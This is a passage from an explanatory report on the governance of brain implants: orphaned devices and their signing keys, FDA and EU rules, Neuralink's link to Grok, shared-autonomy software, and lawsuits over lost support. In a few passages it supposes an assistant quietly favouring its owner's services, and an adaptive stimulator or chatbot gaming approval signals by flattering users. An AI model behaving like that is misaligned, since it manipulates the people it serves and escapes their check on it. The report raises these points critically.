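A sale is probably the most likely outcome when somebody wants the technology, because the key is of little use to creditors on its own but valuable to a company that plans to continue the product. But a buyer might want the technology for something else. Second Sight's successors were mainly interested in Orion, and a similar buyer could own the key to thousands of implants without intending to repair any of them.

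Abbott's method suggests a compromise. A clinician had to hold a wand over the patient's chest, so a thief who stole the signing key would still have had to get close to each patient. The FDA similarly recommends that makers require a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before a device accepts a command that could cause harm. But using the wand also slowed the repair, because patients had to visit a clinic.

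If billions of people merged with AI, they could hardly go to a clinic every time someone found a flaw in their implants, so the updates would have to come over the internet. Whoever held the key for those updates could then change the software in all the implants within hours.

### Why signatures weaken with age

A signature protects an implant only while it remains too hard to forge. RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a large number.

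Suppose a company chooses the primes 61 and 53. It multiplies them to get 3,233, and stores this in every implant together with a second public number, 17. It also calculates a private number, d, which has to satisfy this rule:

17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1)

The result is d = 2,753, which the company keeps secret. To sign an update, the company first reduces the software to a short numerical fingerprint, say 2,790. It then raises 2,790 to the power of 2,753 and divides by 3,233. The remainder, 65, is the signature. To check the signature, the implant raises 65 to the power of 17 and divides by 3,233. The remainder is 2,790, which matches the fingerprint, so the implant accepts the update.

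Anyone who discovers that 3,233 is 61 × 53 can calculate d and sign malicious software that the implant will accept as genuine. They can do this without breaking into the company, even if the company has destroyed its copy of the key. Real systems add further protections and use numbers hundreds of digits long, but they also depend on nobody finding the two primes.

Breaking RSA keys has become easier. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it was broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Two researchers used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to graphics chips, and the second, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, reached 896 bits. Weis said many organisations with large collections of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

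US government standards stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, so a well-designed recent implant should have a longer key, but one designed earlier might not. The FDA recommends cryptography that experts expect to stay strong for the device's whole service life. Schroder and colleagues put the design life of BCIs at 12 to 15 years, but some users may want to keep theirs for 40. Nobody can predict with confidence which methods will still be safe in 40 years, especially when AI is speeding up attacks.

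A maker can replace an ageing key only by sending an update signed with the old one, while the old one is still secure. If the maker closes before doing this, its users' implants will keep the old key, and an attacker who breaks that key will be the only one able to update them.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The warning was about cyberattacks in general, not attacks on implants. The centre said the methods were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. For an implant, that practice includes prompt patching, which orphaned devices don't get.

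### What the Yale study recommends

Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require at least one way of updating a BCI without surgery. Makers should say how long they will support each update, and the system should check the software when it is downloaded, transferred and installed. A login for viewing data should not also permit changes to the settings, and patients should be able to reset logins and turn off wireless connections.

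They also want BCIs to encrypt data leaving the brain. They cite a 2020 survey of seven leading devices, including ones from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink. None supported encryption, though some of the designs may have changed since. Implants have very little power to spare, but the engineers who did the survey built a processor that could encrypt data within 15 milliwatts, which they treated as the safe limit, so the lack of power doesn't rule out encryption.

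Makers should train decoders on examples of misleading signals to guard against them. If the software detects manipulation, it should stop and ask the user what to do next.

Most of this advice is sensible, but some of it fits poorly with how people use BCIs. Schroder and colleagues assume that a BCI needs a connection only when it transfers data or changes settings. Someone who moves a cursor by thought needs one all day, and a person merged with an AI in the cloud would need one permanently. Turning off the wireless link would protect them, but it would also disable the function they got the implant for. And someone who can communicate only through a BCI may be unable to reset a login after an intruder takes over the device.

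Their recommendations are for makers and regulators. None of them covers what should happen to users when the maker no longer exists.

### What the law requires

Until recently the FDA could only advise most makers on cybersecurity. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that applies to sell a "cyber device" must now give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and fixing flaws. It must issue patches on a regular cycle for less urgent flaws, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The section doesn't set a deadline in days or a number of years that the company must keep issuing patches.

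A cyber device is one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts Bluetooth and even the magnetic link between an implant and a clinician's programming unit as an ability to connect, so most modern neural implants should qualify.

The law does little for many people who already have an implant, though. It doesn't apply to applications submitted before 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An older device is covered only if its maker changes it in a way that needs a new review. The Argus II predates these requirements.

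Section 524B also leaves out applications to run a trial, so it doesn't cover the experimental BCIs that Neuralink and Synchron are testing. The FDA recommends that trial sponsors tell participants about cybersecurity risks, submit a list of software components and explain how they would update the device. It doesn't specifically recommend that they submit security test results or a plan for managing flaws. Ethics committees may not make up for this, because most have no cybersecurity expert, as *Mind the gap* points out.

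The case for this lighter approach is that experimental designs change quickly and heavy paperwork could delay treatments for people with few alternatives. But some trial participants keep their implants for many years, and Foulkes and colleagues report that sponsors typically have no long-term plan for them.

The European Union regulates BCIs mainly through its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires makers to take information security into account when they develop software. Schroder and colleagues report that medical BCIs fall into the highest risk class, except those that only monitor the body, which fall into a lower one. This exception applies mainly to headsets, because the regulation puts powered implants in the highest class.

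If an implant maker in the EU goes bankrupt, its member state must ensure that the authorities can still get the device's technical documentation for at least 15 years after the last device went on the market. The documents could help another company understand the implant, but the rule doesn't require anyone to write a patch.

Section 524B has no equivalent rule. It puts duties on the company that applied to sell the device and doesn't mention what happens if that company closes. The FDA recommends that makers keep control of their source code, for example by depositing a copy with an independent third party. It also recommends that makers say when support will end, if they know, and have a plan for transferring the security risks to users, who should expect those risks to grow.

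That may be reasonable for a hospital, which can isolate an old infusion pump from its network or buy a new one. A person with an unsupported brain implant may be able to manage the risk only by turning off the implant's radio, if the maker provided a way to do that.

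## Who controls what a brain interface does?

Control of a brain interface divides into four powers: to see the user's recordings, to change the software, to turn the device off, and to veto a single action. Whoever holds the implant's signing key can change its software. The veto matters when the software misreads a thought, because somebody has to catch the mistake before the device acts on it, for example by sending an email.

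### Who holds the four powers

The table shows the typical arrangement for an experimental BCI that passes requests to an AI assistant. Contracts and designs differ, so some users will have more control than the table shows and some will have less.

| | See the data | Change the software | Stop the device | Veto an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whatever the app displays | Only the settings the app offers | Can stop using it, but may need help to switch it off | Yes, if the system asks first or the user can interrupt in time |
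| Clinician | What the programming unit shows | Settings, but not code | Can switch it off or remove it | Can set limits in advance, but is rarely present |
| Device maker | Potentially everything the implant sends | Yes | Yes, through an update or by ending support | Can build in blocks and confirmation steps |
| AI provider | The requests it receives, and what its assistant sees on the screen | Its own AI model, but not the implant | Can withdraw the assistant | Can make the assistant refuse |
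| Insurer or sponsor | An insurer sees claims, a sponsor sees trial data | Only by asking the maker | Can stop paying or end the trial | No |
| State | Can demand safety data | Can require a review or a repair | Can halt a trial or order a recall | Can ban a type of use, but can't step in at the moment of action |

The user has the best claim to a veto over what a brain interface does but the least control over its software, and the veto is usually part of that software. If an app shows a confirmation prompt before sending a message, the maker can remove the prompt in the next update. The maker can also change what the app displays or remove an off command inside it. A physical switch is harder to take away, but a person who can't move their hands needs someone else to press it.

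One company can appear in several rows. Neuralink makes its implant and sponsors its own trials. When it connected the implant to an AI assistant in autumn 2026, it chose Grok, from SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

### From a thought to a web page

Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) describes a man who imagined saying a sentence, which Neuralink's software turned into a command that Grok carried out. This was more ordinary than the Turkish headline suggests, which means "Elon Musk's brain chip company Neuralink connected the human brain to Grok."

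Kenneth has had ALS for seven years and is in VOICE, Neuralink's trial for people who have lost the ability to speak. Engineers stayed in his home for 72 hours and built eight new features, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the company's account. Neuralink published a video of the results on 29 October.

Suppose Kenneth wants to watch something on YouTube, the site Grok opened in the demonstration. Only he knows this, and no software is involved, until he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by the task. The company's commercial choice of which assistant answers to that phrase has already limited him. The reports mention only Grok.

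The implant picks up activity in the parts of Kenneth's brain that deal with movement and speech. Neuralink wrote the detector that determines whether he is trying to speak. Kenneth used to press a button to start and stop the decoder. That was a heavy burden for someone with ALS, and conversation is more natural without it. But pressing the button also deliberately signaled that he wanted the system to act on his next words. Now the detector has to monitor him constantly, and a mistake could turn a sentence he was only rehearsing into a command. A constant stream of brain recordings would also help Neuralink improve its product, so the company has its own reason to prefer a detector that never switches off.

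Kenneth can check part of this step. A live display shows how strong his signals are and where they come from, so he can try different ways of imagining a word and see which works best. The display doesn't show him how the software has interpreted those signals.

Neuralink's decoder then turns the activity into words. One VOICE participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% errors and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to company figures in Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*. That is fast for someone who cannot speak. But if each word has an independent 5.8% chance of being wrong, the chance that a ten-word request comes out perfectly is:

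(1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 55%

Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and Kenneth can spot them if he sees the text before it is acted on. When he dictates into an iPhone app, the keyboard offers likely alternatives for a word it got wrong. A decoder could also favour certain words for commercial reasons, for example by choosing a sponsor's brand when the signal is unclear. Nothing suggests that Neuralink does this, but a user would struggle to tell such a substitution from an ordinary error.

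The best evidence on everyday accuracy comes from a different implant. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. The decoder got more than 99% of words right in formal tests, and he rated 92% of his sentences in daily life as at least mostly correct. Губайловский compares the two figures in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, but one counts words and the other counts sentences, so the gap between them doesn't measure a drop in accuracy. Errors still add up over long use. If his rating holds for all 183,060 sentences he produced, more than 14,000 were not even mostly correct. He read the sentences as they appeared, so he could correct them.

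Once the words reach Grok, SpaceX's assistant, it has to work out what Kenneth meant. A request to "play something relaxing" lets the assistant choose the site, the video and perhaps a subscription. Commercial interests could most easily influence the result at this step, because the assistant could favour its owner's or a partner's services and the choice would look like a reasonable reading of a vague request. In the demonstration it opened YouTube, which is owned by Google, a competitor of SpaceX in AI, so that example shows no favouritism.

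Finally, Grok takes over the screen and carries out the task. Kenneth can watch, but whether he can stop it depends on how quickly he notices a mistake and how quickly his command gets through. At 75 words a minute, one word takes 0.8 seconds. If he needs two seconds to notice a mistake and Grok clicks twice a second, it will make about five more clicks before he finishes imagining the word "stop". Those clicks could matter on a payment page, though they don't on YouTube.

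The word "stop" would also have to pass through the decoder that may have caused the problem. At the reported error rate, roughly one attempt in 17 would fail. A veto is more reliable if it uses a separate route, such as an eye movement or a button pressed by a carer.

### What Neuralink has not made public

The reporters who covered the demonstration don't say whether Grok asks Kenneth to confirm a task before starting it, or how he interrupts one. They also don't say whether SpaceX receives anything besides the decoded words, or how long either company keeps the data. Neuralink describes the link as an early exploration, so it may not have settled some of these questions.

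Neuralink has used a confirmation step before. In a September video from the same trial, a participant declared his love to his partner. *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (The News International, 2026) reports that he started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. His identity is uncertain, because that article names him as Kenneth Shock, while *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) calls him Terry, the trial's third participant.

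Outsiders may wait a long time for better information. Peer-reviewed data from VOICE were still pending in September, according to Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. The trial runs until October 2028, and its results are due a year later, according to the *NCT07224256* page on FDAAA TrialsTracker, a site that checks whether sponsors publish on time. Those results may include little about Grok, because the trial is about restoring communication.

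### When software helps to steer

The link to Grok greatly increases what Kenneth can do with one sentence. 凤凰网 explains that moving a cursor through a task can take dozens or even a hundred small actions, with the user watching throughout. With an assistant, the user only has to state the goal. The implant has no more electrodes than before and Kenneth communicates no faster, so the extra decisions come from the software. This gets around the slow connection that worries Musk, but it leaves the person deciding less.

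Grok starts working after Kenneth finishes his request. In other systems, the person and the software control the device at the same time, which engineers call shared control or shared autonomy. The software predicts the user's goal from their first, unsteady movements and then helps the user reach it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested this with a cap that records brain activity through the scalp. These signals are much weaker than those from an implant, so software has more room to help. The researchers built two AI copilots, one for moving a cursor to targets and one for picking up blocks with a robotic arm. They report that a paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the usual rate with the cursor copilot. With the robotic arm copilot, the participant moved randomly chosen blocks to random places, which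 was impossible without help. The task involved four blocks, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

The participant has paraplegia, according to Science Media Centre España's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Because paraplegia is paralysis of the legs, this person does not need a BCI to use a computer. The result shows what a copilot can add to a poor signal, and the benefit might be smaller with an implant that already works well.

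For every 39 targets the participant hit with the copilot's help, the participant would have hit about 10 in the same time without it, so roughly 74% of the hits depended on the copilot. That figure doesn't measure how much control the copilot had, because it was trying to infer a goal that came from the participant. With the robotic arm, neither the participant nor the copilot could do the task alone. Both were necessary for every block, so their contributions can't add up to 100%.

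Some designs set the software's authority as a number, often written γ (gamma). In the simplest version:

final movement = (1 − γ) × user's command + γ × software's command

Suppose the user's decoded command is to move right at 10 millimetres a second, and the software predicts that the target is above and would move the cursor up at the same speed. If γ is 0.3, the cursor moves right at 7 millimetres a second and up at 3. If γ is 0.8, it moves right at 2 and up at 8. When γ is 0, the user has full control.

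*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a cursor experiment in which each participant completed 72 trials across three test environments. The experiment compared manual control with three kinds of automatic assistance and with a condition in which participants set γ themselves. The measures were success rate, completion time, path efficiency and throughput. All four concern how well the cursor moved, so a person could score highly on them while contributing very little.

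Even γ doesn't show how much the software changed a particular action. If the user's and the software's commands both point right, the cursor goes right whether γ is 0.1 or 0.9. The setting matters only when the two commands differ.

### How to measure the software's share

*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) proposes a better test, in which researchers keep the decoded brain activity the same and vary only the assistance. For example, they could compare the decoder alone, the decoder with automatic completion, and the decoder with completion that takes account of its own uncertainty. Any difference in the result then comes from the assistance. This works well for a finished sentence but less well for a moving cursor, because users correct their aim according to what they see, and replaying recorded brain activity can't show how they would have responded to a different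 path. To learn that, researchers have to reduce the assistance while a person is using the device.

Nagarajan also suggests asking users whether a finished sentence is really theirs, and counting how often they override the software. But if a user rejects only one suggestion in 100, the suggestions may be excellent, or rejecting them may take so much effort that the user has given up.

To decide how much help to give, Nagarajan proposes a supervisory layer, or gate, which picks one of three modes at each moment:

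mode = π(E, U, S, F, G)

Here π is the rule for choosing, E is the evidence from the decoder, U is the uncertainty, S is what is at stake, F is the user's state (such as fatigue), and G is the goals set by the user or clinician. In fast mode the software acts without asking. In guarded mode it might offer ranked alternatives or ask for a quick confirmation. In slow mode it waits for explicit approval or hands control back. Kenneth's request to open YouTube would presumably qualify for fast mode, unlike a request to send money.

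This is a sensible design, although Nagarajan presents it as a framework for others to test and reports no experiment. The design also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the rule. A company that wants its product to feel effortless has a reason to classify most actions as low-stakes, and users would never see the questions that were skipped as a result.

There is only weak evidence that users want more help whenever it improves their performance, although designers often assume they do, according to *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025). In that study, 24 people used a robot to grasp objects, and they felt less in control as the robot did more of the work. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who could customise the assistance chose settings that scored below the best one, even after they had tried it. A review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy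 for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), describes the same trade-off between performance and agency in BCIs and recommends that researchers measure both together.

More help from software doesn't always improve performance either. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot controlled at home through muscle signals. This help saved the most time when the robot had to travel between rooms and line itself up with distant objects. When the user could see the object up close, manual control was sometimes just as efficient. The user also adapted to the software, placing objects where its camera could see them and asking for a "cup with lid" when "cup" didn't work. By the last day the assisted tasks were faster, with a similar workload, but part of that improvement came from the user's adaptations.

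### When the device affects the user's judgement

In all these examples, the user can compare the result with what they wanted. If Grok opens the wrong site, Kenneth knows, because the system hasn't changed his wish to watch YouTube. With closed-loop stimulation, it is harder to tell who is in control, because the device can alter the state of mind in which the user judges it.

Imagine a woman whose stimulator adjusts itself to treat her depression. Each evening she rates her day, and the software learns which settings earn the best ratings. Let A be her rating, G how well her life is going by the standards she held before treatment, and s the strength of the stimulation. Suppose each unit of stimulation also adds two points to her rating just by making her feel content:

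A = G + 2s

At a strength of 1, G is 5 and she gives the day a 7. At a strength of 2, she has stopped phoning her sister and lost interest in finding work, so G falls to 4, but her rating rises to 8. The software ranks the second setting above the first, and she may well agree if her doctor asks her.

Nagarajan calls this kind of failure "neuroadaptive overfitting". The system adapts to a short-term sign of success while the user's lasting goals suffer:

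change in short-term performance > 0, while change in lasting goals < 0

The term applies only when the assistance changes in response to the user over time. A stimulator fixed at too strong a setting would give too much help, but it would not be learning to please the user. Nagarajan compares the problem to sycophancy in chatbots, which can learn to flatter people when developers train them on human approval.

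Depression also affects judgement, so the goals the woman stated before treatment may be a poor guide for the device. She might have said then that she deserved little and expected nothing, and a device that followed those goals would serve her badly. It isn't clear that her judgement in either state should be final. A doctor can ask her opinion at several settings, lower the stimulation gradually to see whether it changes, and talk to people who know her. If she gives the same answer each time, her approval counts for much more than a rating from a single evening.

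Antidepressants, alcohol and falling in love also change how people judge their lives, but a closed-loop device adds speed and automatic adjustment. So far this is mostly a concern about future devices. The adaptive stimulator the FDA has approved for Parkinson's disease treats a movement disorder, and Nagarajan gives no example of a device misleading a patient in this way.

Antipov describes Kenneth's implant as read-only, so it avoids this problem. Grok can still influence him through what it puts on the screen, as it can influence anyone, but he can look away. Musk's tertiary layer would need to deliver the AI's conclusions directly to the brain. If it could also affect how convincing those conclusions felt, the user's agreement would no longer be an independent check on them.

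### Feeling in control and being in control

People who defend close links with machines often say that the device feels like part of them. That feeling may matter a great deal to their well-being, but it is weaker evidence of control, because people can have it under quite different arrangements for controlling the device.

The sense of agency is the feeling that you are the one doing something. Causal influence means that the outcome depended on what you did or intended. Effective control, which merging with AI is supposed to provide, is the ability to understand a system, change it and stop it in time.

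Suppose a woman uses a BCI to move a cursor. She opens her email at nine every morning, and the software has learned her routine. One morning it steers the cursor to the email icon while she is imagining the same movement. She sees the cursor go where she wanted and feels that she moved it. Later an engineer reruns the software without her brain signals and the cursor takes exactly the same path, which shows that she had no causal influence on the movement despite her sense of agency.

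Whether she had effective control depends on what the software would have done if she had wanted her bank's website instead. If it would have picked up her signal and changed course, she had at least some control and didn't need to use it. If it would have carried on to her email, she had none. The morning would have felt the same to her either way, and she could find out only by wanting something the software didn't predict.

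Patients with the responsive epilepsy device influence each pulse, because their brain activity triggers it, but they don't decide on it and can't veto it. Rita Leggett could decide how to use her device's warnings, but not whether to keep the device.

The feeling of control is some evidence of actual control, because it weakened as the robot took over more of the work in the experiment with 24 people. But the robot was helping with a physical grasp, where people can see the arm depart from what they intended. Software that predicts its user well will rarely do something the user didn't intend, so the feeling should become less informative as AI gets better at prediction. If Musk succeeds in making the AI's solutions feel like the user's own, the user will lose one of the few warnings that the software has taken over.

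### Glasses, phones and other people

One reply is that nobody acts without help. People see through glasses, navigate with phones and trust accountants with their taxes, and few would say they have lost their autonomy. Delegating can be a way of exercising control, and a person who chooses a fast, automatic BCI over one that constantly prompts them may know what they are giving up. Nagarajan accepts that some users will prefer speed or automation.

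The reply is strongest for the people who use BCIs now, because without one they would often depend on another person. Kenneth ordered a coffee without anyone speaking for him. He also phoned his wife, which meant a lot to them because they had got to know each other over the phone. A carer who speaks for someone can misunderstand them too, or say things they didn't mean. The man who used his BCI for 3,800 hours kept a full-time job and controlled his own computer. These people gained control over their lives, even though companies or researchers wrote all the software.

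But in the familiar examples, people can check the result and change suppliers. Someone with glasses can see that they work and buy the next pair elsewhere. A client can read a tax return before signing it and dismiss the accountant. Phones meet these conditions less well, and Altman has said that they control us. A BCI with an AI layer can fail both conditions if the user can't see how it reached a result and can't switch suppliers without surgery. The user may also have to use the device itself to complain about it.

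A user's control therefore depends largely on whether they can give up one part of the interface and keep the rest. Kenneth's phone calls and his link to Grok are separate features, so if he came to distrust Grok, he could presumably stop using it and still talk to his wife. A person whose AI had become a layer of their own mind would find it much harder to identify which part to switch off.

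## What protects implant users now, and what safeguards would work?

People who lose support for an implant can sue the company, the hospital or their doctors, but in the United States they would probably lose. Saver and Saver examined the claims a user could bring and found a serious obstacle to each. Other rules apply earlier, when researchers design a trial or a company applies to sell a device, but few cover what happens afterwards.

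### Why a lawsuit would probably fail

Suppose a man joins a trial of a brain stimulator for depression and gets much better. The sponsor then drops the project for business reasons, the stimulator's battery runs down, and nobody will pay for a new one.

A user whose implant loses support might first argue that he never gave informed consent. Doctors must tell patients about the important risks of a treatment, but if they warned him that support could end, they have generally met that duty, even if the outcome was bad. People can validly consent to an implant with no later support, so a warning in the consent form may protect the doctors and the sponsor more than the user.

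He could sue for malpractice instead. He would have to prove that his doctors fell below the standard of care, which courts usually judge by what other doctors do. Most trials have offered little support after they ended, so a doctor who offers little is following normal practice. He would also have to prove that losing the device injured him. Courts are much more willing to recognise a physical injury than a lost sense of independence or identity, and the sponsor could argue that the trial never showed the device worked. Someone whose symptoms came back worse than before would have a stronger case.

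Patients can sue for abandonment, but the legal definition is much narrower than the one Okun and colleagues proposed. A doctor may end the relationship after giving the patient notice and time to find someone else. Some states accept a claim only if the patient was at a critical stage when the doctor left. These rules work reasonably well for a patient with diabetes, who can find another doctor, but badly for someone whose stimulator only a few specialists can program. Courts also haven't settled whether the duty not to abandon patients applies to researchers.

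A contract claim looks more promising if somebody promised him continued access. But many courts treat a consent form as evidence of a conversation rather than as a contract, and the company that controls the device usually hasn't signed it.

Finally, he could argue that the doctors or the sponsor owed him a fiduciary duty, a duty to put his interests first. Courts generally accept that a patient's own doctor has something like this duty. But a researcher has to serve the study as well as its participants, and a sponsor may never meet the participants.

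Some negligence claims may be possible in future. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deprivation harms" for the return of a severe illness or the loss of a restored ability when a device stops working. It suggests that those who ran the trial could be liable if a court found that they had a duty to maintain the device. It also reports preliminary results from a nationally representative survey, in which 77% of people disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintenance. This suggests that a law creating a duty to maintain devices might be popular.

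### The Amgen cases

The closest precedents involve a drug delivered through implanted hardware. *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a trial in which the biotechnology company Amgen tested GDNF, a protein it hoped would protect the brain cells that die in Parkinson's disease. Surgeons placed a pump in each participant's abdomen and ran tubes from it through the skull into the brain.

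Thirty-four people received either GDNF or a salt water placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Amgen hoped GDNF would improve movement scores by 25% relative to the placebo. After six months, scores had improved by about 10% in the treated group and 4.5% in the placebo group. Seven people got dramatically better, but four of them had been receiving the placebo.

Amgen nevertheless continued the study and gave the drug to everyone. Participants reported marked improvements, and the doctors running the Kentucky site swore it was safe and effective. In September 2004, Amgen stopped all use of GDNF. Several participants had developed antibodies that might attack the body's own GDNF, and some primates in a separate study had developed brain lesions. The participants believed the real reason was money, which Amgen denied.

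The FDA was willing to allow compassionate use, which means giving people an unapproved treatment outside a trial, but left the decision to Amgen. The company consulted eight outside experts, and seven advised it to stop. Eight participants in Kentucky sued.

The participants' consent form said they could choose to continue treatment for another 24 months, but also that the funder might end the study early "for a variety of reasons". The court thought their contract claim was unlikely to succeed, because Amgen had not signed the form. Amgen had signed a separate agreement with the university and the lead researchers, but the participants were not parties to it. The researchers were independent contractors, so their promises could not bind the company. The judges added that even if there had been a contract, the form let Amgen stop for scientific reasons.

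The participants also tried promissory estoppel, a claim that lets people enforce a promise they relied on even without a contract. It failed because any promise had come from the researchers. The court also rejected the fiduciary claim. Foulkes and colleagues report that the judges worried about discouraging companies from running trials and about bypassing the FDA. The judges urged ethics committees to make sure participants know beforehand that they may not be able to continue treatment. Such warnings are fair to future volunteers but would also weaken their legal claims.

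Two participants in New York had made the same three arguments in *Suthers v. Amgen* in 2005 and lost. Both courts were deciding whether to order Amgen to supply the drug before a full trial, so they ruled only that the participants were unlikely to win. But in 2008 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims in *Vinion v. Amgen*.

Saver and Saver think the same reasoning would probably apply to neural implants. The participant has an agreement with the researchers, who have one with the sponsor, but the participant has none with the company that controls the software. Some agreements between sponsors and hospitals promise care after a trial. Participants could claim that the promise was meant for them, but such claims are hard to win.

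A court might rule differently on irreparable harm in an implant case. The Kentucky judges doubted that the participants would suffer such harm without GDNF, partly because it might have been dangerous. A company that abandons a working implant to save money could not make that argument. Foulkes and colleagues also think courts might treat implant users as an exceptional group. The user would still need a promise from the right company, though, so a sponsor that wanted to give participants enforceable rights could sign an agreement with them.

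That would help only while the sponsor had money. If it went bankrupt, a participant who won in court would have to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

People without such a promise can't rely on a general right to experimental treatment either. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients from the rules on unapproved drugs. In 2007 a federal appeals court found no constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of testing. Unlike the patients in those cases, who wanted to start a treatment, implant users already have the device inside them, but no court seems to have treated that difference as a reason to create a new right.

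### What research rules and FDA approval leave out

Federal rules require researchers to tell volunteers how long a study should last, that they can leave at any time, and when the researchers might remove them from it. The rules don't require a warning that a sponsor may stop the study for business reasons. Saver and Saver quote a form from a depression trial under which "you or your third party payer" must pay for new batteries. They think a statement that short probably satisfies the rules.

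An ethics committee, which US rules call an institutional review board, has most of its power before a trial begins. It can reject a trial that has no plan for what happens after it ends, but the rules don't clearly require it to. After the trial, the committee has no approval left to withdraw. It can threaten to reject the same team's next proposal, but this has little effect if the company has closed.

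When a company applies to sell an implant, the FDA considers whether the device is safe and effective. No statute or regulation clearly requires the agency to consider whether the company can keep supporting the device. The agency is even less likely to consider this under the faster 510(k) route, in which the company mainly shows that its device is similar to one already on the market. A patient can therefore learn little from FDA approval about whether the company will still exist in ten years.

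International ethics guidance is stricter. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, first adopted in 1964, sets out principles for medical research. Its current version (2024) requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, post-trial care for "all participants who still need an intervention identified as beneficial and reasonably safe" (quoted in Saver and Saver). The sponsors, the researchers, the health system or the government may provide this care, and researchers should tell volunteers about the arrangements.

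This leaves several important things open:

- How much benefit is enough, and who judges it? The BROADEN participants who wanted to keep their stimulators disagreed with the trial's overall result.
- How long must the care last? Someone with a lifelong illness may need it for 40 years.
- Who has to pay if the sponsor, the health system and the government each expect another to do it?

The declaration also covers only research participants, so it doesn't protect ordinary patients such as most Argus II users. It isn't law in itself. According to the American Medical Association (2024), many countries have written it into their laws or regulations, but the main US rule on federally funded research doesn't specifically refer to it. The declaration has addressed care after a trial since 2000, before anyone enrolled in the Amgen, BROADEN or NeuroVista trials.

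Funders may have more influence because they control the money. Foulkes and colleagues report that some grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now require a long-term care plan for patients. An NIH working group has also suggested letting participants join follow-on studies that pay for upkeep, and having Medicare cover devices between the end of a trial and FDA approval. But like an ethics committee, a funder eventually loses most of its influence, in its case once it has spent the money.

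### What ethics committees do in practice

In an international survey that Foulkes and colleagues cite, 88% of researchers running neural implant trials said they had included plans for continued access in their submissions to ethics committees. In 77% of cases, the consent agreement also covered these plans. The researchers reported these figures themselves, and a plan may promise very little.

For *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, Bassil and Jongsma (2025) searched the Dutch register of medical research and found 78 studies in which surgeons would implant a neural device. They asked the secretaries of the 11 committees that had reviewed these studies whether the members had discussed removal, continued access, later care, psychological harm and who was responsible for what. Eight committees declined, mostly because they lacked the resources or saw legal problems. The other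 three supplied answers for 29 studies.

The committees discussed removing the implant in only 8 of the 29 studies. They discussed continued access in 12, care and support in 13, and each party's responsibilities in 18. They considered psychological harm in 8, but mainly the stress of implantation. They rarely asked how losing a device might affect someone.

This is sometimes understandable. Most of the studies involved deep brain or spinal cord stimulators, which Dutch hospitals already provide as standard care, so participants could expect ordinary doctors and insurers to take over. For the two BCI studies, where no such system existed, the committees did discuss what would happen afterwards. One recommended giving participants four options: full removal, partial removal, continued use with maintenance, or leaving the device in place but switched off.

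Some committees also won improvements. One objected to a plan to remove an implant after a year, because the Declaration of Helsinki called for continued access for people who benefited. Another study's contract would have let the manufacturer stop paying for the system and battery if it found continuing "inappropriate, impractical or inadvisable". The committee told the researchers to use a standard national contract that doesn't allow this. A third intervention concerned a leaflet that gave the battery life as three to six years in one place and up to twelve in another.

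In one spinal cord study, however, participants heard about their options only after the trial had ended, too late to consider them when deciding whether to have surgery.

Only three committees answered, so the percentages can't describe Dutch practice as a whole. Bassil and Jongsma also relied on the secretaries' summaries instead of the original plans, and some plans may have covered these points without any discussion. The study still shows that a committee can obtain better terms by asking before the trial, and that whether it asks depends heavily on who happens to review the trial.

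### Laws on brain data

Much recent lawmaking on neurotechnology concerns privacy. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and some of their business partners. Saver and Saver warn that it may not cover brain recordings that go directly to a device maker. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana followed in 2025.

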